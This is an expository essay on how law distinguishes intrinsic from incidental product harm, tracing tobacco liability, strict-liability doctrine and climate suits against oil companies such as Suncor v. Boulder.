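# Intrinsic and incidental harm: how law sorts dangerous industries, and where frontier AI fits

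## What makes a harm intrinsic or incidental

Laws on dangerous products rest partly on a distinction between intrinsic and incidental harm. A harm is intrinsic if the product causes it when it works as designed and people use it as sold. A cigarette, for example, damages the smoker's health even when the maker has made it well, labelled it honestly and sold it to an adult who smokes it in the ordinary way. Incidental harm comes from a defect, an accident or misuse, and the product could do its job without it. An encryption program, which scrambles messages so that only somebody with the right key can read them, ordinarily harms nobody, but a programmer may leave a flaw that exposes a customer's bank details, or a criminal may use the program to hide a plot.

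No regulator labels harms "intrinsic" or "incidental". The two terms cover several legal tests that courts, licensing bodies and treaty negotiators apply under other names, and those tests can give different answers for the same product. This matters when people reason from an older industry to a newer one, as they now do with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. For example, in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, draws lessons for AI from tobacco, asbestos, opioids, leaded gasoline, oil spills and the industrial chemicals known as PFAS. Companies profited from all of these while doing great harm, which is enough for Strine's point. But an oil spill is an accident that the oil company would rather have avoided, while selling cigarettes is a tobacco company's whole business, so a rule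 that makes spills rarer may not reduce deaths from smoking.

Lawmakers have mostly relied on four arrangements. Under negligence law, a person who fails to take reasonable care pays for the resulting harm. Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if they took reasonable care, so the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. Licensing applies before any harm occurs, by barring anyone from selling the product or beginning the activity without official permission. Under self-regulation, the industry writes and enforces its own safety rules, with or without government oversight.

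Strict liability does not cover every harmful product. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers whose Restatements summarise US case law, set out the rule for products in 1965. *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness*, in the law journal InDret, reproduces the text. A seller is liable even if he "has exercised all possible care", but only if the product has a defect that makes it unreasonably dangerous. The rule may therefore not cover a well-made cigarette, which is harmful but not obviously defective.

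People often confuse intrinsic and incidental harm with hazard and risk, two terms used by toxicologists and food regulators. The World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as an estimate of the probability that cancer will occur at some level of exposure. The European Union's food safety agency, EFSA, makes the same distinction for food, where the amount of a contaminant present and how often people eat it affect the risk but not the hazard. Whether a harm is intrinsic depends on where it comes from, not on how large it is. A deadly virus in a locked freezer is a great hazard but a small risk if the lock holds, and its harm is incidental because somebody has to drop the vial or steal it. A single cigarette is a much smaller hazard than the virus, but its harm is intrinsic.

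### Four tests

At least four questions hide inside the distinction.

The most obvious test is whether harm occurs in ordinary use, that is, whether anyone still gets hurt when the product has no defects and its intended customer is using it.

A different test is whether redesign or care could remove the harm without removing the benefit. American product law uses a version of it. Under the Restatement of 1997, which InDret also reproduces, a product has a design defect when a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks and omitting that design leaves the product not reasonably safe. A saw can cut fingers as well as wood, but a blade guard prevents most of the injuries and still lets the saw cut wood.

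Strictly, the size of the legitimate uses affects whether a harm is worth tolerating, not where it comes from. In practice people confuse the two questions, and "intrinsically harmful" often means something like "harmful, and not good for much".

The last question is who gets hurt and whose act causes the harm. A skier who breaks a leg chose to ski. When a drunk driver runs over a pedestrian, who did not choose the risk, the law can consider the driver's responsibility before the carmaker's.

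Six products show how the answers combine.

| Product | Harm in ordinary use? | Can redesign or care remove it and keep the benefit? | Legitimate uses | Who gets hurt, and by whose act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Yes | No, unless e-cigarettes count as a redesign | Small | Smokers, by their own act; people nearby, by the smoker's |
| Petrol | Yes | No, as far as carbon dioxide goes | Very large | Everyone, by the acts of all drivers together |
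| Rabies vaccine | Sometimes, as a side effect | In part | Very large | The patient, by a doctor's act |
| Dynamite | Usually not, though a careful blast can still throw rock | In part | Large | Neighbours, by the blaster's act; victims of crime, by the criminal's |
| Encryption | No | Flaws, yes; criminal use, hardly | Very large | Victims of crime, by the criminal's act |
| Pathogen research | No, while the organism stays contained | Leaks, mostly; misuse of published results, hardly | Large | The public, by an accident or a stranger's act |

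Only the cigarette has nearly the same answer in every column, and petrol is the clearest case of disagreement. The official American figure, from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Greenhouse Gas Emissions from a Typical Passenger Vehicle*, is that burning one US gallon of petrol creates 8,887 grams of carbon dioxide, or about 2.35 kilograms per litre. A gallon of petrol weighs about six pounds but produces about 20 pounds of gas, because most of the gas's weight comes from oxygen in the air. A car that covers 11,500 miles a year at 22.2 miles to the gallon burns about 518 gallons and emits 4.6 tonnes. Different accounting methods change the figure, but none brings it near zero. *Carbon Dioxide Emissions Coefficients* (2024), from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), gives a slightly lower 8.49 kilograms a gallon for finished petrol because it counts the ethanol that refiners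 blend in as emitting nothing.

A catalytic converter treats other pollutants in a car's exhaust, but pollution control devices cannot reduce its carbon dioxide, according to *Reduce Climate Change* on the US government's fuel economy website. The reaction that moves the car also produces the gas. Drivers can instead burn less fuel, or a different fuel. Lead, by contrast, could be removed. Refiners once added it to petrol and later took it out, and cars adapted to unleaded fuel went on running. Petrol therefore carried one harm that redesign could remove and another that it could not, so whether it is intrinsically harmful depends on which harm is meant.

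Petrol belongs with cigarettes under the tests of ordinary use and redesign, but with vaccines under the test of legitimate use, because vehicles still need it to carry food to shops and patients to hospitals. Its pattern of injury differs from both. One driver's 4.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year makes no measurable difference. The damage comes from the combined emissions of millions of drivers, and it falls on people who may not own a car. Unlike a smoker's widow, who can name the brand of cigarettes, they cannot identify whose fuel harmed them.

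The rabies vaccine can injure a patient even when it is properly made and properly injected, so the harm counts as intrinsic under the ordinary-use test. But hardly anyone would class the vaccine with cigarettes, because it prevents a disease that kills almost everyone who develops it. American lawyers call it an "unavoidably unsafe" product, meaning a useful product that present knowledge cannot make safe for its ordinary use. They accept that the harm is intrinsic but don't hold it against the product.

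A harm can be incidental even when the maker cannot design it out. The harm from encryption, the model case, is incidental because nearly all users never cause it. Programmers can fix flaws, but a criminal hiding a plot uses the same feature that protects everyone else, and anyone who finds a weakness built in for the police can exploit it too. A legislator who assumes the maker can remove this harm will write a rule that engineers cannot satisfy. Pathogen research presents a similar problem, since better containment prevents leaks, but a poisoner can read a published method as easily as a vaccine maker can.

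The result of the redesign test also depends on how the product is described. *Tobacco Litigation, E-Cigarettes, and the Cigarette Endgame* raises the question of whether e-cigarettes are a reasonable alternative design for cigarettes, and suggests that a lawsuit on that basis is worth seriously considering. If a cigarette is a device for delivering nicotine, a less harmful design may well exist, but if it is a roll of burning tobacco leaf, none does, because the smoke is the product. Similarly, an electric car is a redesign of "personal transport" but not of "petrol". Lawyers can be expected to choose the description that helps their side, and the test provides no way to decide which description is right.

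### Tobacco as a class of its own

Tobacco-control groups argue that tobacco is unlike any other product. In UN News' *WHO hails Mauritius, Netherlands for tobacco control measures but global risks remain*, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, head of the World Health Organization (WHO), says that no other product companies sell kills half of its users when used exactly as the maker intended. *Why comparing social media and tobacco misses the point* (2026), by the British charity Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), calls tobacco the deadliest consumer product ever sold and says that it kills nearly two-thirds of long-term users. In *FCTC 2030*, the secretariat of the global tobacco treaty (WHO FCTC) says that tobacco kills "up to half" of the users who do not quit. These figures are hard to compare because they cover different groups (all users, long-term users and users who never quit), but any of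 them would be extraordinarily high for another product on open sale.

WHO's *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026) reports more than 7 million deaths a year among some 1.2 billion tobacco users and the people around them, and finds no safe level of exposure. More than 1.6 million of the dead, over a fifth, are non-smokers who breathed other people's smoke, so smokers do not harm only themselves. Addiction also makes "by their own act" an incomplete description of the harm smokers suffer. In the countries that have run a standard survey, over 60% of smokers on average say they intend to quit.

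Taken literally, the claim that tobacco is unique depends on the word "users". Weapons also kill when they work as designed, though mostly not the people who bought them. Petrol causes harm in ordinary use, and vaccines harm some patients. Tobacco stands out because it does badly in every column of the table. The harm is enormous and comes with normal use, no accepted redesign of the burning cigarette removes it, and there is no large benefit to weigh against it. A smoker would dispute the last point, and pleasure is a benefit, but the number of smokers who want to stop is a reason not to rate that benefit very high.

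A company whose product harms by accident can make it safer and sell as much as before, but a cigarette company that wants fewer of its customers to die has to sell fewer cigarettes or sell something else. WHO describes this as an "irreconcilable conflict" between the tobacco industry's interests and those of public health. ASH is still wary of calling sugar, gambling or social media "the new tobacco". It thinks the comparison is more useful for understanding how governments respond to powerful industries than for judging which harm is worse. That caution seems sound, because an industry can lobby like the tobacco companies even if its product is unlike tobacco.

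### Things "dangerous in themselves"

Long before modern safety regulation, judges tried to sort products into two kinds, with little success. In the early nineteenth century, a person injured by a badly made product could usually claim only under a contract with the seller, a requirement lawyers call privity. A passenger injured in someone else's defective coach had no contract with its builder, and so generally had no claim against him.

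In 1852 New York's highest court made an exception to the privity requirement, under which a careless seller was liable only to the person he had contracted with. Mary Ann Thomas's doctor had prescribed extract of dandelion, a harmless medicine. Her husband bought some from a druggist in Cazenovia, who had it from a New York druggist, who had it from Winchester, a dealer in plant extracts. The jar was labelled as dandelion but held belladonna, a deadly poison that looks, smells and tastes much like it. Mrs Thomas had spasms and became deranged, and for a time those around her thought she would die. In *Thomas v Winchester*, Chief Judge Ruggles let her recover from Winchester although she had never dealt with him. He reasoned that a man who builds a wagon badly is liable only to the buyer, because injury to a stranger is not a natural and necessary result of his carelessness. With a falsely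 labelled poison, somebody's death or serious injury was "almost inevitable", so Winchester's duty came from the danger of his trade and not from his contract. The Historical Society of the New York Courts, in *Thomas v. Winchester, 1852*, places the case in the process that broke down the privity requirement.

Thomas v. Winchester is an odd foundation for a class of intrinsically dangerous things. Belladonna is hazardous, but Winchester sold extracts for medicinal use, and Mrs Thomas was poisoned because the jar was mislabelled. The harm was therefore incidental, as defined above.

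The exception became a list: poisons, explosives, loaded guns. Lawyers then had to argue over what belonged on it. In a 1912 English case, a brazing lamp burst and injured its owner. According to the Scottish Law Reports, one judge, Hamilton, found that such a lamp was not a dangerous article, while his colleague Lush preferred to decide the case on the basis that it was "dangerous in itself". In a 1929 Scottish case about contaminated ginger beer, counsel for the injured customers argued that a ginger beer maker was like a dealer in gelignite, according to a 2010 annual lecture of the law-reporting body ICLR. The court disagreed.

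Meanwhile Judge Benjamin Cardozo had made the list much less important in New York. Donald MacPherson was thrown from his Buick when a wheel with rotten wooden spokes collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another firm and had not inspected it. The company argued that a manufacturer could be liable to a stranger only for things "whose normal function it is to injure or destroy". Cardozo (1916), in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, replied that New York courts had already held the makers of a scaffold and a coffee urn liable, though a coffee urn is not made to destroy things. He held that an article is a thing of danger if it is reasonably certain to endanger life when carelessly made. If the maker also knows that people other than the buyer will use it without new tests, the maker must take care. Buick knew of the danger because it had designed the car to reach fifty miles an hour, and it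 knew others would use the car because it had fitted three seats and sold it to a dealer who meant to resell it. Cardozo dismissed the distinction between inherent and imminent danger as "verbal niceties". Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented, noting that the supplier had sent Buick eighty thousand wheels without a known case of bad wood and that the car was doing only eight miles an hour. He thought, probably correctly, that the court was stretching an exception further than it ever had before. A legal textbook quoted in *One Step Forward Two Steps Back (2026)* credits Cardozo with having "substantially abolished" the privity rule in negligence.

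English courts still drew this distinction in 1922, when the Court of Appeal heard *Hodge and Sons v Anglo-American Oil Co*, a case about a petrol barge that had exploded during repairs and killed several people. Lord Justice Scrutton said he did not understand the difference between a thing dangerous in itself, such as poison, and a particular thing that careless construction had made dangerous. The second seemed worse to him, "a wolf in sheep's clothing instead of an obvious wolf". Yet he stated the law as he found it, and the law required less care where the victim had less chance of seeing the danger. If a barge that has carried petrol is dangerous in itself, its owner must take reasonable precautions, though a warning to a competent repairer may be enough. If it is dangerous only because somebody cleaned it badly, the owner owes strangers no duty unless he knows of the danger.

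The distinction lost its main use ten years later, in *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932). A friend had bought May Donoghue a ginger beer in a café in Paisley. The bottle was of dark glass, and she said that a decomposed snail floated out of it after she had drunk some. Lord Moncrieff, the first judge to hear her claim, said he could not understand the principle behind the law's one exception for dangerous goods. The House of Lords divided three to two in her favour. Lord Buckmaster, dissenting, held that a manufacturer owes nothing to a stranger unless the article is dangerous in itself or he knows of a danger in it, and that nobody could suggest ginger beer was dangerous in itself. Lord Atkin set out a general principle of negligence, under which people must take reasonable care to avoid acts that they can foresee would be likely to injure their neighbours. A neighbour is anyone so closely affected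 by the act that the person doing it ought to have them in mind. Citing Scrutton's wolf, he called the old distinction "unnatural" as a way of deciding whether a legal right exists, but he accepted that the nature of a thing may call for more care and may widen the range of people to whom one owes it.

So danger became a matter of degree. A dealer in gelignite and a maker of ginger beer both owe care, and the dealer owes a great deal more. (For a few activities, such as blasting, courts went further and imposed strict liability.)

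In each of these cases, people were hurt because something had gone wrong: an incorrect label, a rotten wheel, a badly cleaned barge, a snail. The judges had to decide who should pay for the carelessness, and Cardozo and Atkin showed that "dangerous in itself" is a poor test for that purpose. Neither was considering a product that injures people even when its maker has done everything right, so these cases don't prove that intrinsic harm is a confused idea.

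### Whether things can carry values

Philosophers of technology have had a parallel argument over whether an object can be good or bad apart from the people who use it. The American political theorist Langdon Winner made the best-known case that some objects can be political in his essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). He made two claims that readers often merge. The first is that a design can settle a dispute in somebody's favour. His example was the low bridges over Long Island's parkways, which the planner Robert Moses was said to have built to keep buses, and the poor and Black New Yorkers who rode them, from reaching the beaches. Later scholars have disputed the story. The second claim is that some technologies are inherently political because they require a particular arrangement of power, or at least fit one much better than its rivals. Winner's clearest example was the atom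 bomb, because any society that keeps one, whatever its ideals, needs a strict chain of command to control it.

Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, defended the opposite view in a 2014 essay whose title begins "Guns don't kill, people kill". For Pitt, values are what move people to choose one thing over another, and only people have them. The plans of a Long Island bridge show measurements and materials, but no values. If Moses wanted to keep people off the beach, the prejudice was his, and a planner with innocent reasons could have ordered the same bridge at the same height.

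Pitt seems right that a bridge has no values. Even if his whole thesis is correct, some products may still be intrinsically harmful, because a product can cause harm without having values. Tobacco smoke causes cancer even when nobody wishes smokers harm. Similar reasoning applies to control in Winner's example of the bomb. The bomb needs a chain of command because of what it can do, and it would still need one if all its owners were kind.

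Both men in the quarrel rely on a useful thought experiment, which is to keep the object and change the people using it. If an honest user has the encryption program instead of a criminal, the harm goes away, so Pitt's slogan is about right in that case. But cigarettes still harm a different smoker, and a gallon of petrol still produces 8,887 grams of carbon dioxide when the driver has better intentions. Pathogen research falls somewhere in between, because honest scientists remove the danger of a deliberate release but can still have an accident.

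## Liability for products that harm in ordinary use: tobacco and fossil fuels

Cigarettes harm smokers however careful the manufacturer is, yet for decades cigarette makers were among the hardest defendants to beat in product law. American smokers began suing them in 1954, but nobody who sued in the 1950s and 1960s won, according to *New Theories of Cigarette Liability* (Grant, 1994). A manufacturer could be sued over a stray contaminant, such as a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, but sellers were often protected when the danger was present in every packet and known to every buyer.

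The tobacco companies refused to settle, and smokers dropped more than a hundred early suits without a judgment. In the early cases that continued, judges held that the companies could not have foreseen the harm, and negligence law does not require anyone to guard against an unforeseeable risk. By the 1980s the companies were arguing instead that the danger was too obvious for smokers to complain about. Grant calls this reversal ironic. Between those two periods there must have been a time when the companies knew more about the danger than their customers did, and this later cost them a great deal of money.

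### Good tobacco and the rabies vaccine

Much of the protection came from section 402A of the 1965 Restatement, which made sellers strictly liable for defective products. William Prosser, the law professor who drafted it, at first required only that a product be "unreasonably dangerous to the consumer". The American Law Institute's council worried that a jury might find all whiskey or all cigarettes unreasonably dangerous, which would make every distiller and cigarette maker liable for ordinary sales. The council therefore added the word "defective", so that a plaintiff had to show something wrong with the product beyond the danger itself. Prosser told the members that he was "rather indifferent" to the change but could see the point. Givelber (1998), in *Cigarette Law*, quotes his explanation, which leaves little doubt that the drafters had particular industries in mind. Grant adds that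 some advisers feared liability would destroy the tobacco companies.

Comment i, an official note to the section, defines a product as unreasonably dangerous only if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer, with the knowledge common in the community, would expect. Good whiskey passes this test although it makes people drunk, but whiskey containing a dangerous amount of fusel oil, a by-product of distilling, does not. Butter passes despite its cholesterol. "Good tobacco" passes although smoking may be harmful, but tobacco containing something like marijuana may not.

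Comment i rests on the idea that the buyer knows and accepts the danger, and that the maker cannot remove it without giving up the product. This argument is reasonable when applied to someone who drinks whiskey at weekends, but weaker for a smoker who started at fifteen and has tried several times to stop. It does not apply to his wife, who breathes the smoke without having bought the cigarettes. Courts nevertheless took the comment seriously. In *Green v. American Tobacco*, after twelve years of litigation, a federal appeals court held in 1969 that comment i ruled out strict liability, a reading it had rejected a year earlier.

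Comment k protects the makers of unavoidably unsafe products. The Climate Change and Public Health Law Site's *Special Liability of Seller of Product for Physical Harm* (2002) reproduces the comment, which uses the rabies vaccine of the time as its main example. Because rabies is so deadly, selling the vaccine is justified despite its side effects. If the maker prepares it properly and provides proper directions and warnings, the vaccine is not defective and strict liability does not apply. Without this protection, a company that had to pay for every bad reaction might stop making the vaccine. The comment treats new and experimental drugs the same way when nobody has had time to establish their safety, provided that experience so far justifies selling them.

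A distiller does not have to show that whiskey benefits anyone, as long as drinkers know what they are buying. A vaccine maker needs a real benefit and a proper warning, but the patient need not know much about vaccines. Both sellers escape strict liability because the harm is intrinsic, although the word "strict" suggests roughly the opposite. Page (1983), in *Generic Product Risks*, complained that courts applying comment k had in effect returned to negligence, since an injured patient could win only by showing that the company had acted unreasonably.

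### California's ten years of immunity

In 1987, California turned comment i into a statute. It was part of a compromise among insurers, doctors, manufacturers and plaintiffs' lawyers that ended a long political fight over the state's injury law, as the California Supreme Court recounts in *Myers v. Philip Morris Cos* (2002). Section 1714.45 of the Civil Code barred product liability suits over any "inherently unsafe" product if ordinary consumers knew it was unsafe and it was a common product for personal consumption, "such as sugar, castor oil, alcohol, tobacco, and butter". (Castor oil came from comment i, where Prosser had noted that Mussolini's regime used it for torture.) People could still sue over a manufacturing defect or a broken express warranty.

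California's immunity for tobacco companies took effect on 1 January 1988. The next year a state appeals court complained that the legislature had drafted the section so poorly that it could be read in two opposite ways. After reviewing the legislative history, the court chose the broad reading, which gave the companies "nearly complete" protection.

The strangest consequence came in *Richards v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), in which a former shipyard worker with asbestosis, a lung disease, had sued several asbestos manufacturers. Owens-Illinois, one of them, pointed out that he had also smoked for more than forty years. Under Proposition 51, a voter-approved California measure, each defendant pays for pain and suffering only in proportion to its share of the fault. If a jury assigned, say, 30% of the fault to the cigarette companies, Owens-Illinois would pay correspondingly less, even though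 the worker could not collect that 30% from anyone.

The state Supreme Court unanimously refused to let Owens-Illinois assign part of the fault to the cigarette companies. The judges read the statute as resting on the principle in comment i that a company breaches no duty by supplying pure tobacco to people who know the danger and want it anyway. Without a breach, the cigarette companies had committed no tort, so the jury had no fault to assign to them. If the statute had only spared them from paying damages, their fault would have remained and the jury could have counted it.

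About eight months later the legislature removed tobacco from the list and ended the manufacturers' immunity, effective 1 January 1998. It had found in 1995 that illness from smoking cost California $5.6 billion a year. Cigarettes were as inherently unsafe in 1998 as in 1988, but the legislature no longer treated that as a reason to shield their manufacturers from liability. The California Civil Code's *Section 1714.45* (2023) still protects the makers of sugar, alcohol and butter, as well as shops and distributors that sell cigarettes.

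The repeal left a ten-year gap in tobacco companies' liability. Betty Jean Myers smoked from 1956 until 1997 and learned in April 1998 that she had lung cancer. She argued that the repeal covered her claim because she had fallen ill after it took effect. In *Myers* the Supreme Court disagreed in part. Selling pure cigarettes was not a tort between 1988 and 1997, so holding the companies liable for those sales would have applied the repeal retroactively. They remained immune for what they did in those years, whenever the illness appeared, but not for what they did before or after. Smoking in all forty-one years presumably contributed to Myers's cancer, so a jury would have the difficult task of deciding how much of the harm to attribute to the immune ten.

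In a companion case, *Naegele v. R.J. Reynolds*, the court limited the immunity to dangers inherent in tobacco. Smokers could still argue that the companies' additives had exposed them to further dangers. Comment i had drawn the line between good and doctored tobacco with marijuana in mind, but that line could now determine whether a cigarette company owed large damages.

### Trying the design test on a cigarette

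Even where tobacco companies have no special immunity, a smoker who sues one must prove that the product was defective. Under the 1997 Restatement, that usually means proposing a reasonable alternative design. Suppose a woman with lung cancer sues the maker of her cigarettes, which had no manufacturing flaw. She must propose a design that the company could have sold instead, that would have made her cancer less likely, and that smokers would have accepted as a cigarette.

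A plaintiff might propose a cigarette without nicotine as a safer design. People would probably smoke fewer of them, but the company would answer that nicotine is what its customers are paying for. A cigarette with a filter that stopped all the smoke would be safer still, but nobody would buy it.

Grant proposed the low-tar cigarette as the safer design. He argued that high-tar, high-nicotine brands are defective because the same companies already sold milder ones, and a company can hardly call a design impractical when it sells it. But the milder brands turned out not to be much safer. Smokers who are used to a certain amount of nicotine draw harder on them, or cover the ventilation holes in the filter with their fingers, and take in much the same smoke. Even if the low-tar design had worked, smokers could have recovered only for the extra harm from the stronger brand, and a smoker of the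 mildest cigarette on the market would have had no claim. The remaining candidate is the e-cigarette, but it is unsettled whether that is a safer cigarette or a different product.

The claim fails if no design is both safer and acceptable to buyers, because the harm is then intrinsic to the product. The test works well for unnecessary dangers, such as a saw without a guard, but it provides no basis for liability when the danger is inherent in the product, however many people the product kills.

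### Holding a whole product defective

Some lawyers concluded that a court should be able to find an entire type of product defective, even without a safer version to compare it with. They call this categorical liability. The best-known example is *O'Brien v. Muskin*, which the New Jersey Supreme Court decided in 1983. A young man had dived into an above-ground pool holding about three and a half feet of water. His hands slid apart on the vinyl floor and his head struck the bottom. The court held that even if no better floor material existed, a jury could find the pool defective because its risks outweighed its usefulness.

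Page described such cases by distinguishing generic risks, which are present in every unit of a product, from manufacturing flaws. A manufacturing flaw, such as a foreign object in a jar of mayonnaise, endangers only the few people who get the bad jar. Some generic risks come from the feature that makes the product useful, such as a knife's sharp edge, while others contribute nothing to the product's purpose. For example, doctors used to give pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriage, and it later caused cancer in some of their daughters. The cancer risk did nothing to help the pregnancies, but no redesign could have removed it from the drug.

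Page argued for strict liability at least where a generic risk was unknown at the time of sale, which is narrower than the categorical liability he is sometimes thought to support. His reasons were partly that it would give companies a modest incentive to improve safety and partly that consumers are entitled to expect products without hidden dangers. This rule would help the daughters of women who took DES but would do little for anyone who started smoking after the warnings.

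Givelber's main argument, which he applied directly to cigarettes, is that a manufacturer that has to pay for the injuries its product causes will raise the price to cover them. Buyers can then decide whether the product is worth its full cost. Grant gives the example of a widget. If one widget in 10,000 causes an injury costing $10,000, and the maker has to pay, each widget costs about a dollar more. Widgets remain legal, but people who don't think they're worth the extra dollar stop buying them. The price of a packet of cigarettes in the 1990s included very little of the damage from smoking, so the fact that millions of people bought them was weaker evidence than it seemed that they were worth their full cost. Givelber wondered how many people would smoke at $25 or $40 a packet.

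This argument applies to any harmful product, including whiskey, butter and cars, so Givelber needed a reason to begin with cigarettes. He answered that tobacco may be the only product that nobody can use safely and that has no apparent substantial use beyond satisfying a craving it created. He was probably right about tobacco. But a court that adopted his answer would have to decide how useful a product is, and opponents of categorical liability most wanted to keep that question away from juries.

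James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, the law professors whom the Institute chose to draft its new Restatement, were chief among those opponents. In 1991, they called it "fantasy" to expect judges to settle the fate of politically unpopular products such as cigarettes and alcohol, and predicted that judges would refuse to enter "the political thicket". They also doubted that courts were competent to do it. A jury can compare a saw with and without a guard, but to decide whether the world would be better off without whiskey, it would have to weigh the pleasure of drinking against liver disease and road deaths, and then guess what people would drink instead. Different juries might reach opposite verdicts on the same product.

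This seems a strong objection to verdicts that would drive a product off the market. It has less force against Givelber's proposal to make the product carry its costs, although that might also have driven cigarettes off the market. The objection also depends on someone other than a jury dealing with the problem, and the federal government was doing little about tobacco. In 2000 the Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* that Congress had not given the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate ordinary cigarettes.

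Henderson and Twerski's position mostly prevailed. New Jersey's legislature undid much of *O'Brien* in 1987. The 1997 Restatement requires plaintiffs to show an alternative design even when they argue that the product is too dangerous to sell at all. It allows one narrow exception, for a product so dangerous and of so little use that no reasonable person would choose it. The drafters' examples were trivial products, such as a toy gun that fires hard pellets and a novelty cigar that explodes. Givelber reports that a draft had listed tobacco among the products that always need an alternative design, but the Institute's members voted to remove it. The Restatement therefore does not settle whether tobacco products could ever fall under the exception.

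### What worked against tobacco

Plaintiffs began to win when they shifted attention from cigarettes themselves to the companies' conduct. They first tried this in the 1980s, arguing that the companies had failed to warn smokers. Jurors were unsympathetic because they thought everybody knew the risks of smoking. Then, in *Cipollone v. Liggett* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the federal law on packet warnings displaced most claims that the warnings were too weak, but it allowed claims of deliberate fraud.

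State governments sued to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers, which avoided the defense that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke. By Givelber's count, only eleven of the forty states' complaints expressly relied on product liability. Others alleged negligence, for example in marketing to children, and a few did not use injury law at all. The companies settled with Mississippi for $3.7 billion, Florida for $11.3 billion and Texas for $15.3 billion. A proposed national deal in 1997 would have capped the companies' future liability, but it needed an act of Congress and collapsed.

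In November 1998 the four largest tobacco manufacturers signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep paying after that. They also stopped using billboards and cartoon characters in advertising and closed the industry's research committee. Individual smokers kept the right to sue.

The payments average roughly $8 billion a year, while California alone had put its yearly losses from smoking at $5.6 billion, including indirect costs. The companies raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a packet within days, so future smokers paid much of the bill. Because the payments also rise and fall with the number of cigarettes sold, the agreement works rather like a tax and gives the states a financial interest in continued smoking. It achieved a little of what Givelber wanted from categorical liability, though at far less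 than $25 a packet, and no court had to hold that a cigarette is defective.

In the federal government's own case, *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found that the major tobacco companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public, violating a racketeering law that Congress had passed mainly against organised crime. They had denied what they knew about disease and addiction, adjusted nicotine to keep people smoking, and sold "light" brands as healthier while knowing that smokers compensated by inhaling more deeply or smoking more. The companies' two successive defences, that the danger was unknown and then that it was common knowledge, had left out the period in between, when this deception took place. The judgment ran to well over a thousand pages, but the remedy was modest. An appeals court had already ruled that the government could not use this law to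 take the companies' past profits, so Kessler ordered them to publish corrective statements and stop using terms such as "light" and "low tar".

In Connecticut, a cancer survivor sued R.J. Reynolds over the addictiveness of its cigarettes. She had evidence that the company purposely made cigarettes that increased daily consumption, regardless of the extra carcinogens smokers would take in, and a jury found for her. The company appealed, arguing that comment i barred any such claim against a seller of good tobacco. The state Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2016, according to Justia's *Izzarelli v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co*. Connecticut juries weigh several factors to decide whether a product is more dangerous than a reasonable consumer would accept, so an obvious danger does not by itself decide the case.

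*Izzarelli* comes closest to liability for intrinsic harm, because the cigarettes worked as designed and the plaintiff used them as intended. But she challenged a design choice that the company could have made differently. A cigarette company that had told the truth from the start, done nothing to strengthen the addiction and not marketed to children would have avoided most of these cases, even though its cigarettes would still have killed customers, perhaps in smaller numbers.

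### Suing over petrol

The lawyers who sue oil companies have studied these cases closely. Burning petrol produces carbon dioxide however it is refined, so a claim for defective design is weak. The suits rely instead on nuisance (unreasonable interference with public rights or with other people's land), trespass and deception. Comment i gives the companies little defence, since it concerns people who knowingly consume a product, and the owner of a flooded house may have consumed very little. Columbia Law School's *Supreme Court Agrees to Hear Fossil Fuel Companies' Appeal* (February 2026) reported more than thirty pending cases by states, tribes and local governments.

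The most important case is from Colorado, where the city and county of Boulder sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018 over local damage from climate change. Courthouse News reports that in their complaint they blame the companies' conduct for flood, fire, hail, rain, snow, wind and invasive species. The suit has not reached trial. The companies argue that one county is trying to regulate the world's emissions, and that federal law displaces state law on that subject (known as preemption). Colorado's Supreme Court disagreed. In a passage quoted in the Center for Climate Integrity's *Boulder and Exxon's Coming Supreme Court Clash, Explained*, it held that the claims "seek compensation for allegedly tortious conduct" and do not seek to regulate emissions.

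The US Supreme Court heard the companies' appeal, *Suncor v. Boulder County*, on 5 October 2026. *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that the argument kept returning to what the case was about. Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, told the justices that it was "about deception and about producers", not emissions. Justice Elena Kagan noted the resemblance to suits against tobacco and opioid companies, but suggested that Boulder's theory seemed to treat the companies as responsible for excessive emissions. Justice Brett Kavanaugh saw a "wall of precedents" limiting what states may do about pollution from elsewhere. The companies' broadest claim, that the structure of the Constitution by itself forbids such suits, was poorly received. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that people often sue in their own state over harm from conduct in another.

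Kagan's two remarks identify a real difficulty. In a tobacco fraud case, the chain of causes is fairly short. The company lied, and the smoker believed it, kept smoking and fell ill. Boulder has to show that the companies' deception kept fuel sales higher, that the extra fuel warmed the climate, and that the added warming made the local damage worse. The more strictly a court confines the case to deception, the smaller the share of the damage Boulder can recover. If Boulder claims for all the warming from the companies' products, the case becomes one about selling fuel, which is lawful, and Boulder's own residents have been buying the fuel.

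Courts have dealt before with cases where the victim could not identify who made the harmful product. Many daughters of women who took DES did not know which company had made their mothers' pills. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let them recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market, so a company with a fifth of the sales would pay a fifth of the damages. Several other courts, as Page records, refused to follow. This method suits carbon dioxide better in one way, because every tonne adds to the same stock in the atmosphere and there is no need to trace the damage to a particular producer's tonne. Richard Heede estimated in 2014 that nearly two-thirds of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions since the 1750s could be traced to ninety producers. But petrol, unlike a pill, does its damage after someone other than the producer or the victim burns it. Heede's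 figures measure each producer's share of the fuel, so they can't be used to decide how much of the blame should pass to the driver.

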